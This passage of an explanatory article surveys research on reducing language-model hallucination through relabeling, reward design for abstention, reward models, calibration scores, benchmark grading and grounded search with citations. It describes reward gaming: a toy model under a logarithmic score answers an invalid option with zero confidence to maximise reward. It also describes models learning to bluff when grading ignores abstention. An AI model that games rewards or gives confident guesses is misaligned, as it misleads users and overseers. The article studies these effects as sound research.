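| WeaklyKnown | 31% | 43% |
| Unknown | 3% | 8% |

Few Unknown labels became outdated, but many WeaklyKnown ones did. So a developer who relabels only the questions a model never answers correctly will avoid most of this problem.

Some of the movement was chance. When the researchers tested the untrained Qwen2 model twice, about 5% of the questions in these two categories combined moved up, compared with 11% after training. Labels also went out of date because questions moved down. After training, 9% of Qwen2's HighlyKnown questions had fallen below MaybeKnown, compared with 1% of Llama 3's. None had fallen that far when the researchers retested the untrained Qwen2.

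### Training in order of familiarity

Li and colleagues used the new labels for a second round of training. The first round used only the questions that were MaybeKnown at the start. The second used those that were MaybeKnown after the first round, including some that had originally been Unknown. It also included 20% of the HighlyKnown questions to keep the model from forgetting facts it already knew. They expected that learning to recall some facts would make related ones easier to learn.

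| Model | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 29.9% | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 | 31.6% | 39.2% | 39.6% |

Most of the improvement on test questions came from the first round. The second added less than a point, and further rounds added nothing for Qwen2. Training Qwen2 longer on the original questions didn't raise its best score above 33.0%, so the updated selection seems to have helped a little. It also raised accuracy on the test questions that had been HighlyKnown, from 85.0% to 86.9%.

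The paper's abstract gives a more impressive figure, a 24% increase in the knowledge the model acquired, but this was measured on the training questions. The first round added 15,533 questions to Qwen2's HighlyKnown category, and the second added 3,732 more, which is 24% of the first gain.

The order of examples can also matter within a single round. As the previous section described, Dang and colleagues reduced forgetting by training a model on unknown facts first and known ones last, a method they call KnownPatch. Even when only 5% of the examples were known, this order preserved old facts better than a random one. They found a similar benefit with real questions from EntityQuestions, so the benefit doesn't depend on the invented biographies used in most of their experiments.

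KnownPatch takes less work than filtering a whole data set, because the developer only has to find a few examples that the model already knows. But like freezing or self-distillation, it gives the model no practice at abstaining, so the model could still make up a location for Benedict.

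## Training on feedback about the model's own answers

Suppose a developer asks the model where Benedict is, lets it write its own reply and scores it. The model loses points for naming the wrong county but not for saying it doesn't know. Over thousands of questions, RL should make bad guesses rarer, and nobody has to find out beforehand which facts the model lacks. This was the core of Goldberg's case for RL. The method depends on a grader who can tell right answers from wrong ones, and on rewards that make a doubtful guess lose points on average.

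### When a guess is worth making

Let $r_{\text{right}}$, $r_{\text{wrong}}$ and $r_{\text{abstain}}$ be the rewards for the three kinds of reply, and let $p$ be the model's chance of being right. Answering earns $p\,r_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{wrong}}$ on average, which is more than abstaining earns when

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

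The cut-off $c/(1+c)$ from the previous section is the case where the rewards are 1, $-c$ and 0.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the first two rows, abstaining scores no higher than a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. RL makes higher-scoring replies more likely, so it should lead to the behavior the formula describes without the model having to calculate anything.

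Kang and colleagues compared the second and fourth rows, using the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as in their SFT experiments. On TriviaQA, the model could answer or write "I don't know". On MMLU, it could choose a fifth letter, E, to abstain. If the model can do no better than a random guess on an MMLU question, guessing earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. It should therefore guess when abstaining earns −3 and abstain when abstaining earns 0.

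Both trained models gave the correct answer a higher probability on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, one model made more random guesses and the other abstained more. Unlike in the SFT experiments, the researchers didn't need to relabel any training questions. The same three rewards applied to every question, and the model learned when abstaining brought more reward than answering. The experiment also shows that RL alone doesn't prevent guessing, since both models trained on their own answers and one learned to guess.

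### How a group of answers can replace a list of known facts

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with an RL method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

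where std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are some invented results for groups of eight.

| Question | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Average reward | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.875 | −2.65 |
| What is the spin-off film about Han Solo called? | 3 | 1 | 4 | −0.125 | 0.13 |
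| Where is Benedict located? | 0 | 1 | 7 | −0.875 | 2.65 |
| Where is Benedict located? (second try) | 0 | 0 | 8 | −1 | No abstention to reward |

Abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the cut-off of 0.5. Each group therefore works like a small sampling test of what the model knows. The labels that developers use for SFT can go out of date as the model changes, but GRPO avoids this problem by repeating the test throughout training.

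Wei and colleagues tested whether it would help to list the questions a model can't answer before training it. They sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the questions the model never got right. During training, they rewarded the model for abstaining on the marked questions and penalized any other reply to them. This slightly raised the rate of wrong answers on CRAG, the factual test they trained for, from 19.4% to 21.9%. They think this happened because the list stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

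### How much the choice of reward matters

The next table shows how the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 did on CRAG without retrieved text. I calculated the abstentions from the other two columns.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" on questions the model never got right | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
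| RL that scores abstentions as wrong | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| RL that scores abstentions as 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

After ordinary SFT, the model stopped abstaining altogether and its wrong answers rose by more than 26 points, as Schulman's argument predicts. RL with right-or-wrong rewards also eliminated abstention, so the important difference seems to be whether training ever rewards an abstention more than a wrong answer, rather than whether the developer uses SFT or RL.

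Training with the three-way reward cut the model's wrong answers by 28.2 points and its correct answers by only 1.4 points. SFT with rewritten replies cut wrong answers by only 5.0 points and correct ones by 14.3 points. The advantage also held on three other question sets that weren't in the training data. On Natural Questions, wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% and correct ones barely changed.

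The most direct test of guessing gave the trained models retrieved text along with hard CRAG questions that almost none of them could answer. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of the questions and got the other 15.5% wrong. The models trained by ordinary SFT or with right-or-wrong rewards gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

The model trained with RL also declined fewer questions needlessly on an unrelated task, the school math problems in GSM8K. The model trained on rewritten replies declined 91.3% of the questions, although the untrained model had got 83.0% right. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

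A developer can adjust the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried three values with retrieved text.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A higher threshold led to more abstentions and fewer wrong answers, as the formula predicts. The researchers concluded that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judged the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the score the middle model was trained on. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, the last model scores 3.1 and the middle one −1.6.

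Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, varied the reward from question to question, based on how the model's sampled responses to each question turned out. Their method beat a fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 data sets, so the fixed reward remains a strong baseline.

### A model that never abstains

The second try at the Benedict question shows a limit of all these methods. All eight answers are wrong, so they get the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If a model abstains with probability 0.15 on each sample, 73% of groups of eight will include at least one abstention. If the probability is 0.001, fewer than 1% will. Training a model first with ordinary SFT or right-or-wrong rewards may therefore make it harder for later RL to bring abstention back.

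One solution is to include some abstentions in the SFT data, as Goldberg suggested. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that careful supervised training on abstentions before RL can help a model abstain when it should. It also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

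The prompt can also introduce the phrase "I don't know." Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, added an instruction to every math problem telling the model to reply with that phrase if it didn't know the answer. They then trained four models with RL on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers. In one test, a chat version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters declined 30% of the unanswerable problems before this training and 8% after it. The prompt still included the instruction, but the model had never been rewarded for following it during training.

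The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with ones made unanswerable by removing or changing necessary information, and rewarded the model for declining them. The Qwen model's refusal rate rose to 85%, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%.

Earlier training affected how fast the models learned to decline unanswerable problems. The chat versions of Qwen and Llama often reached a high refusal rate within the first 50 training steps, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model took 100 to 150. Prior SFT probably helps, but it isn't always necessary. A 1.5-billion-parameter math model hardly learned to decline when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but it did learn when 30% were.

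However, recognizing an unanswerable question is different from recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge. In this experiment, "I don't know" received no reward on a problem that had an answer, even if the model couldn't solve it. If $q$ is the chance that a problem is unanswerable, the average reward is $(1-q)\,p$ for answering and $q$ for declining. For a problem that clearly has an answer, $q$ is 0 and the model should always guess.

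Shi and colleagues argue that their models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, because the refusals carried over to factual questions. But those were questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. A better test would use questions that have an answer the model lacks, like the one about Benedict.

### Graders who don't know the answer

The experiments so far used questions with reference answers. In RLHF, the person judging a reply often has no reference answer and may not know where Benedict is either.

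We can work out how much this matters. Suppose graders accept every right answer but also accept a fraction $f$ of wrong ones because they sound convincing. If the threshold with perfect graders is $t$, the model now does best by answering when

$$p > \frac{t - f}{1 - f}$$

With rewards of 2, −3 and 0, the threshold $t$ is 0.6. It falls to 0.5 if graders accept 20% of wrong answers, and to 0.2 if they accept half. Once they accept 60%, it reaches 0, and the model should always guess. This happens even if graders don't prefer false answers, as long as they miss enough of them.

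Raters may also dislike abstentions. If they can't check a confident answer and so prefer it to "I don't know" 80% of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher, whether or not it is true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes this argument about RLHF in general and cites earlier work for the claim that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

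Direct measurements are more mixed. Wei and colleagues compared an RLHF-trained version of Llama with the same model without that training, both closed-book. On CRAG, the RLHF version gave fewer wrong answers (35.3% compared with 44.5%). On Natural Questions, wrong answers rose from 49.2% to 60.8%, and correct ones fell from 43.9% to 23.3%. RLHF can therefore help or hurt depending on the questions, and we can't tell from these results alone whether the raters' preferences were responsible.

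There is also evidence from GPT-4. OpenAI plotted its answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after RL, and found that the pre-trained model was well calibrated and that RL made it less so. This doesn't show that raters rewarded bluffing, because any reward for choosing the best answer pushes that answer's probability toward 1, even if the grader never makes a mistake.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

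A reward model is also a language model, so it may have to score claims it knows nothing about. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. For familiar questions, half the training answers were correct. For unfamiliar questions, the answers were all correct in one training set and all wrong in the other. On new unfamiliar questions, the first reward model tended to predict 1 and the second 0, whether or not the answer was correct. They had found the same fallback to a blind guess with SFT.

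A reward model does more harm when it overestimates the chance that a claim is true than when it underestimates it. Suppose a claim in a biography has a 30% chance of being true, and the reward is 2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one. Including the claim earns −1.5 on average, so the model should leave it out. If the reward model gives it a 90% chance of being true, including it seems to earn 1.5 on average, and RL will encourage the model to make more claims like it. If the reward model's estimates are too low, the model only leaves out some true claims.

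The researchers tested this on the biographies and plot descriptions from their earlier experiment. They trained one reward model on responses from GPT-3.5 and another on responses from Llama 2, the model they were trying to improve. An automated checker called FActScore labeled both sets of responses, giving 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one.

GPT-3.5 may give true details that Llama never learned about a little-known film. The checker gives the response a high score, so a reward model built on Llama learns to score unfamiliar details highly. The knowledge mismatch is now in the reward model's training data instead of the demonstrations. When Llama writes the responses itself, its unfamiliar details are more often false, so a reward model trained on those responses learns to give such details lower scores. Kang and colleagues call a model trained this way a conservative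 reward model.

| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Both kinds of RL improved on SFT, and the conservative reward model roughly tripled the gain for biographies. The model trained with it made at least as many true claims as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. For *The Whales of August*, the SFT model had invented a town. After RL, the model wrote only that the film was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. It correctly described *Sam and Friends* as featuring puppets but wrongly called it a series of short films.

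The comparison doesn't show that pessimism alone caused the improvement. The conservative reward model had also trained on text much more like the text it later scored, which could have made it more accurate in general. The researchers also used FActScore both to train the reward models and to evaluate the results, so any errors in its scores would also affect the final figures.

This approach still needs a source of truth, but uses it less often. FActScore was too slow and expensive to score every response during RL, so the researchers used it to label a smaller set and scored the rest with the reward model.

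### Rewarding a stated confidence

Instead of fixing a threshold, a developer can train the model to state its confidence, with RL as well as with SFT. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with a reward that covers both the answer and the confidence. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $q$ now be the stated confidence:

$$R = c - (c - q)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating that probability, $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the reward also favors answers that are more likely to be correct.

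Not every honest scoring rule has this second property. The logarithmic score is another standard rule, which adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The model again does best with $q = p$, and then expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.34$, this is about −0.30. A model can do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores 0.

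The same thing happened in a small experiment. The model had to predict which of several numbered options would come next, but it could also answer −1, which was not a valid option. With the logarithmic score, it soon answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time, which made its calibration nearly perfect and its accuracy 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by only about 0.02 on average. A toy task can't show how well this works on real questions, but it shows why a developer shouldn't reward calibration alone.

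### Whether right-or-wrong tests keep models guessing

When training rewards answers only for being right, a model gains nothing by abstaining, and most public tests of language models use the same grading. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that this grading is the main reason hallucinations survive later training. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper explains separately where false answers come from and why they persist.

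The first part concerns base models. Imagine a test with equal numbers of true statements and random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times (\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The error rate is how often the model writes something false. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false replies. $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pre-training tends to keep small.

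For example, suppose a birthday never appears in the training data and writers always give a date when asked for one. The model can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, so it misclassifies half of the test. There are 364 false replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The error rate must therefore be at least 1 − 2/364 − $\delta$, or about 99.5% minus $\delta$.

Kalai and colleagues estimated how often this happens from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, about 20% of new birthday questions probably concern people who don't appear at all, and a base model should get at least about that share wrong. This estimate is for large samples. With a million training examples, the exact lower bound is only about 8%, because it subtracts a margin for chance.

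The theorem predicts errors even when the training text contains abstentions. Much as in the best-imitator argument, a calibrated model learns how often the writers abstained, not how often it should abstain itself. This does not make hallucination inevitable after further training. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could avoid it by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

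The second part is about grading. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", the threshold is 0 and guessing is always the best strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its guidelines suggest that an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

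The mathematics of this second part is simple and hard to dispute. It is less clear how much leaderboards affect models. A public benchmark isn't usually the training reward, and the paper doesn't measure how often developers reject a more cautious model because it scored worse. A developer could penalize wrong answers in training and accept slightly lower accuracy, as OpenAI apparently did with one of the models below. The argument is better supported when developers use the same grading as a training reward, because Wei and colleagues and Shi and colleagues saw abstention nearly disappear in those cases.

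The theory also leaves out part of the knowledge mismatch. Under it, a reply is correct, wrong or "I don't know", based only on the prompt and the reply. This doesn't cover a question about Benedict from someone who hasn't said which Benedict they mean. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their categories don't account for how serious an error is.

### Telling the model how a test is scored

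In a later version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proposed that existing benchmarks state their penalties in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. The prompt for a question might include the rule that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. Under either rule, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.75. The same model could then guess only when guessing is harmless.

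They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, it improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. When there was no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

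The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. With a penalty of 9, a negative score means that a model was right on less than 90% of the questions it answered, even though the prompt's scoring made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Changing the instructions isn't enough to fix overconfidence in models like these. Training on such rubrics as well might work better, but this experiment didn't test that.

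### How often recent models abstain

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 post about the research, includes SimpleQA results for two of the company's reasoning models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

Although o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, it gave about three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracts 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Still, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong slightly more often than right when it answered, so it guessed too often for a threshold of 0.5.

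Hallucination rates vary widely among 2026 models. The website Live in the Future relayed results from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. The test defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These numbers are second-hand, so small differences between them are weak evidence, but the gap between 36% and 86% is large. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so if the figures are accurate, it answered about 37% wrongly and abstained on about 6%.

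## Training the model to answer from sources it can read

A trainer who looks up Benedict in an encyclopedia has the answer on the screen, but the training example includes only the reply, not the entry. A developer can close this gap by putting the entry into the model's context, so that the model can copy "Hubbard County" from the text instead of relying on what it learned in training. Basing an answer on supplied text, often with citations, is called grounding. According to The Decoder, Schulman said in his 2023 talk that retrieving and citing sources was another part of the solution to hallucination.

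In the notation of the best-imitator argument, let $s$ be the source text. If the demonstrator writes only what the source supports, $\pi(y \mid x, s, z)$ is the same for every $z$, so a knowledge mismatch does no harm. SFT can also teach the model a more general skill. Learning to find an answer in a passage lowers the loss on every grounded demonstration, whereas memorizing "Solo" helps with one question. The model can also use this skill to answer questions about films that weren't in its training data.

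### One conversation with and without its sources

Suppose a user asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The trainer searches the web, reads that *Solo: A Star Wars Story* is a 2018 film about the character's early life, and replies "Solo". The user then asks who directed it, and the trainer replies "Ron Howard" from memory. The probabilities below are invented.

| Reply | What the model has in its context | Probability of the name | $-\ln p$ |
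|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | The question | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Solo | The question and the search result | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Ron Howard | The conversation so far | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Ron Howard | The conversation and the first search result | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Ron Howard | The conversation and a second result that names the director | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The model still has to guess the name if its context contains only the question, but adding the search result lets it read the name, and the loss is close to zero. That result doesn't mention the director, though, so the second reply still uses information the model doesn't have. The trainer would have to run another search to fix this, even though they already know the answer.

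A developer can also train the model to search. The trainer's search query counts toward the loss, because the model has to learn to write queries. The search result stays in the context but, like the user's words, doesn't count toward the loss.

### How WebGPT learned to search and quote

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied this idea to GPT-3 at OpenAI, a year before ChatGPT. They built a text-only web browser that works in a loop:

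1. The model receives a written summary containing the question, part of the current page and its past actions.
2. It writes one command, such as searching Bing, clicking a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage.
3. The browser carries out the command and produces a new summary, which is the model's only memory of earlier steps.
4. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it receives the question and its saved quotes, and writes an answer that cites them.

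GPT-3 didn't know the format of these commands, so contractors demonstrated them using a graphical version of the browser that showed essentially the same information and allowed the same actions. The transcript includes what the demonstrator searched for, read and quoted, which deals with much of the knowledge mismatch. The team collected 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations on Reddit. The browser blocked Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy answers from them.

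The researchers first trained the model on the demonstrations with behavior cloning. They then asked people to compare pairs of answers, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The best version of WebGPT, which didn't use RL, answered each question 64 times, browsing separately each time, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest.

| Comparison, all with the 175-billion-parameter model | How often raters preferred the first |
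|---|---|
| Best of 64 answers against behavior cloning alone | 68% |
| RL against behavior cloning alone | 58% |
| Best of 64 answers against the demonstrators' answers | 56% |
| Best of 64 answers against the top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

Ties count as half. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the citations and hired new raters, who got much shorter instructions. The 56% suggests that feedback added something to the demonstrations, since a perfect imitator would score 50%, though one that avoided the demonstrators' occasional slips could score slightly higher.

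These percentages don't isolate the effect of grounding, because everyone except the Reddit users had the browser. They also measure preference rather than truth. The researchers didn't measure hallucination directly because raters found subtle cases hard to spot. They report that the remaining false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, not wild inventions.

### Why citations help the people who rate answers

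Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, said on Talk RL that the raters didn't necessarily know anything about the topics, and that judging detailed answers without citations would have been really hard. With citations, a rater who has never heard of Benedict can check whether the quoted passage places it in Hubbard County. The previous section showed that a model gains more by guessing when graders accept more wrong answers, so easier checking should also discourage guessing.

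Nakano and colleagues told raters to judge whether each claim had support, rather than research the facts themselves. Even so, a comparison took about ten minutes, and two raters agreed only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also warned that this procedure rewards a model for picking quotes that raters find convincing, even if those quotes don't fairly represent the evidence.

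### GopherCite and Sparrow

DeepMind released two related systems in 2022. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters. The system sent the user's question to Google, so the model didn't learn to search. The model then read long extracts from the results and wrote an answer followed by a quotation. A constraint on its output ensured that the quotation matched the source word for word.

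GopherCite was also trained without human-written demonstrations. The researchers gave the base model a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of cited answers, and fine-tuned it on only the 5,000 or so that contractors rated highly. The same model therefore wrote the demonstrations and learned from them, with the same pages to read in both cases.

Raters found the model's answer plausible and the quotation sufficient to support it for 80% of short factual questions from Natural Questions and 67% of ELI5 questions. Human-written answers to the Natural Questions set, paired with Wikipedia passages, scored 83.5%. The model's 80% on Natural Questions came from choosing the best of 64 answers, whereas the fine-tuned model's first answer met the standard only 50.4% of the time.

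The researchers trained GopherCite to answer every question, but they could make it decline by substituting "I don't know" for any answer with a low reward-model score. When it declined 30% of questions, about 90% of its remaining answers met the standard on Natural Questions and about 80% did on ELI5. The table converts these figures into results per 100 questions.

| Questions | Declined | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Supported minus unsupported |
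|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Natural Questions | 30 | 63 | 7 | 56 |
| ELI5 | 0 | 67 | 33 | 34 |
| ELI5 | 30 | 56 | 14 | 42 |

If an unsupported answer does as much harm as a supported one does good, declining this often helps only on ELI5. If it does twice as much harm, declining helps on both. Each test had only about 120 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

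Sparrow applied the same approach to conversation, where some messages need a source and others, such as "How are you?", don't. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed raters four possible replies at a time, two with search results and two without. The raters' choices trained the reward model to judge both which reply was better and whether it needed evidence. The finished system's decisions about when to show evidence matched the raters' around 90% of the time. When it showed evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. The researchers also fact-checked a small set of ordinary conversations themselves and judged around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

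These were research systems, but ordinary chatbots now search the web too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its turns over the whole study period, and all four chatbots searched more often as time went on.

### What a recorded search still leaves out

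WebGPT's transcripts record what a demonstrator read but not what they already knew. Under the rating instructions, a claim was acceptable if it had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, so an answer could include facts from outside the quotes. A small model may lack some of these facts even if every contractor considers them common knowledge.

A demonstrator's knowledge can also affect the search. Someone who grew up near Benedict might search for "Benedict Hubbard County" to find a page to cite. The model then trains on a query that already contains the answer, and may learn to guess a county before searching. A demonstrator might also skip a page because they know the subject well enough to tell that it is unreliable. The transcript would show which link they clicked but not why. These effects are possible but unmeasured, and they follow from the same argument as the unsourced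 answer about Ron Howard.

### Learning to search without demonstrations

With RL, the model can learn from its own attempts at searching. In *Search-R1* (2025), the model can search several times while it works on a question, and the results go into its context before it continues. According to *SAGE* (2026), this kind of training bases the reward on whether the final answer exactly matches a known one. Developers therefore need good questions with reliable answers, but not expensive recordings of people searching.

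The training text now contains both the model's own words and text retrieved by the search engine. *Erase to Improve* (2025) masks the retrieved text, much as SFT masks the user's words, so training changes how the model searches and reasons but doesn't directly reward it for reproducing what it retrieved. *Search-R1* warns that training without such a mask can have unintended effects. The model would likely learn to write out web pages from memory, which is another way of copying a writer who knows more than it does.

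A model trained this way can learn to search when it needs to, rather than when a demonstrator would have needed to. But what it learns also depends on the search engine. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a model quickly stopped searching when searches during training returned random text. With a basic keyword search, it gradually searched more. Better search engines led to more stable training and better final results. A developer who trains a model with one search engine and releases it with another should therefore check that the model's search habits still suit the new engine.

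Developers also differ in where they get the search results used in training. *ZeroSearch* (2025) uses a second language model to simulate the search engine, while DeepResearcher trains on the live web, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

Rewarding only the final answer leaves two problems. As with other right-or-wrong rewards, the model gains nothing by abstaining when its searches fail. And a correct answer from memory earns full reward even if the pages the model found don't support it, so a model can learn to search well without learning to cite accurately.

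### Deciding when to search

Current models differ widely in how often they search. Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to four of them. Whenever a model searched, they also collected its answer to that prompt with search turned off. A judge model scored the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Factuality without search |
|---|---|---|---|
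| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

Searching raised factuality for three of the models but slightly lowered it for Claude, which searched most often. Each row covers a different set of prompts, so the table doesn't show which model is most factual. The judge is also imprecise, since its scores were within one point of people's scores only 67 to 77% of the time.

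The models' answers scored higher on prompts where the models chose not to search. The researchers concluded that models are good at judging when they can rely on memory. That may be right, but those prompts could also have been easier, and the comparison doesn't show how the models would have scored on them with search.

Developers can use instructions to influence whether a model searches. When the researchers gave o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. GPT-5.3-chat still searched on only 140, so most of the difference between the two seems to come from the models themselves.

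### Sources that are wrong

A model can follow its source exactly and still give a false answer. When asked on the TruthfulQA test whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT drew on an unreliable page and replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the test's questions when its prompt encouraged caution, while WebGPT almost always answered. WebGPT was still more truthful overall, with 75% of its answers true.

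GopherCite showed no improvement on this test. Menick and colleagues explained that a quotation can support a false answer, for example when the source describes a fictional world.

The model may also have stored the right answer when the page is wrong. Suppose it would give "Solo" a probability of 0.97 from memory, but the page it finds gives the film's name as "Kessel". If every demonstration followed its source, the model has learned to write "Kessel". If the demonstrators had corrected bad sources from memory, the model might have learned to overrule good ones with its own guesses. SFT on a fixed set of demonstrations can't easily teach the model which to trust, because that depends on whether its memory or the page is more reliable on that question. RL with reference answers could in principle reward the better choice, as long as some training questions come with misleading pages.

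### Whether cited pages support the claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. The 11 proprietary models nearly always linked to working pages, and at least 80% of their citations led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the specific claim only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the group.

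Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 let the models search more, but the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

These scores may be too low because the method applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counted a claim as unsupported if the judge model was uncertain. Scores also depend on the test, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality.

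Chatbots also add claims that are not in the pages they retrieve. Amani and colleagues split answers into individual claims and compared them with every page the chatbot had retrieved, including pages it didn't cite. At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any of those pages. For ChatGPT, these claims scored 2.84 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. The unsupported claims probably came from the model's memory, so an answer based on retrieved pages can still contain the guesses that retrieval is meant to prevent.

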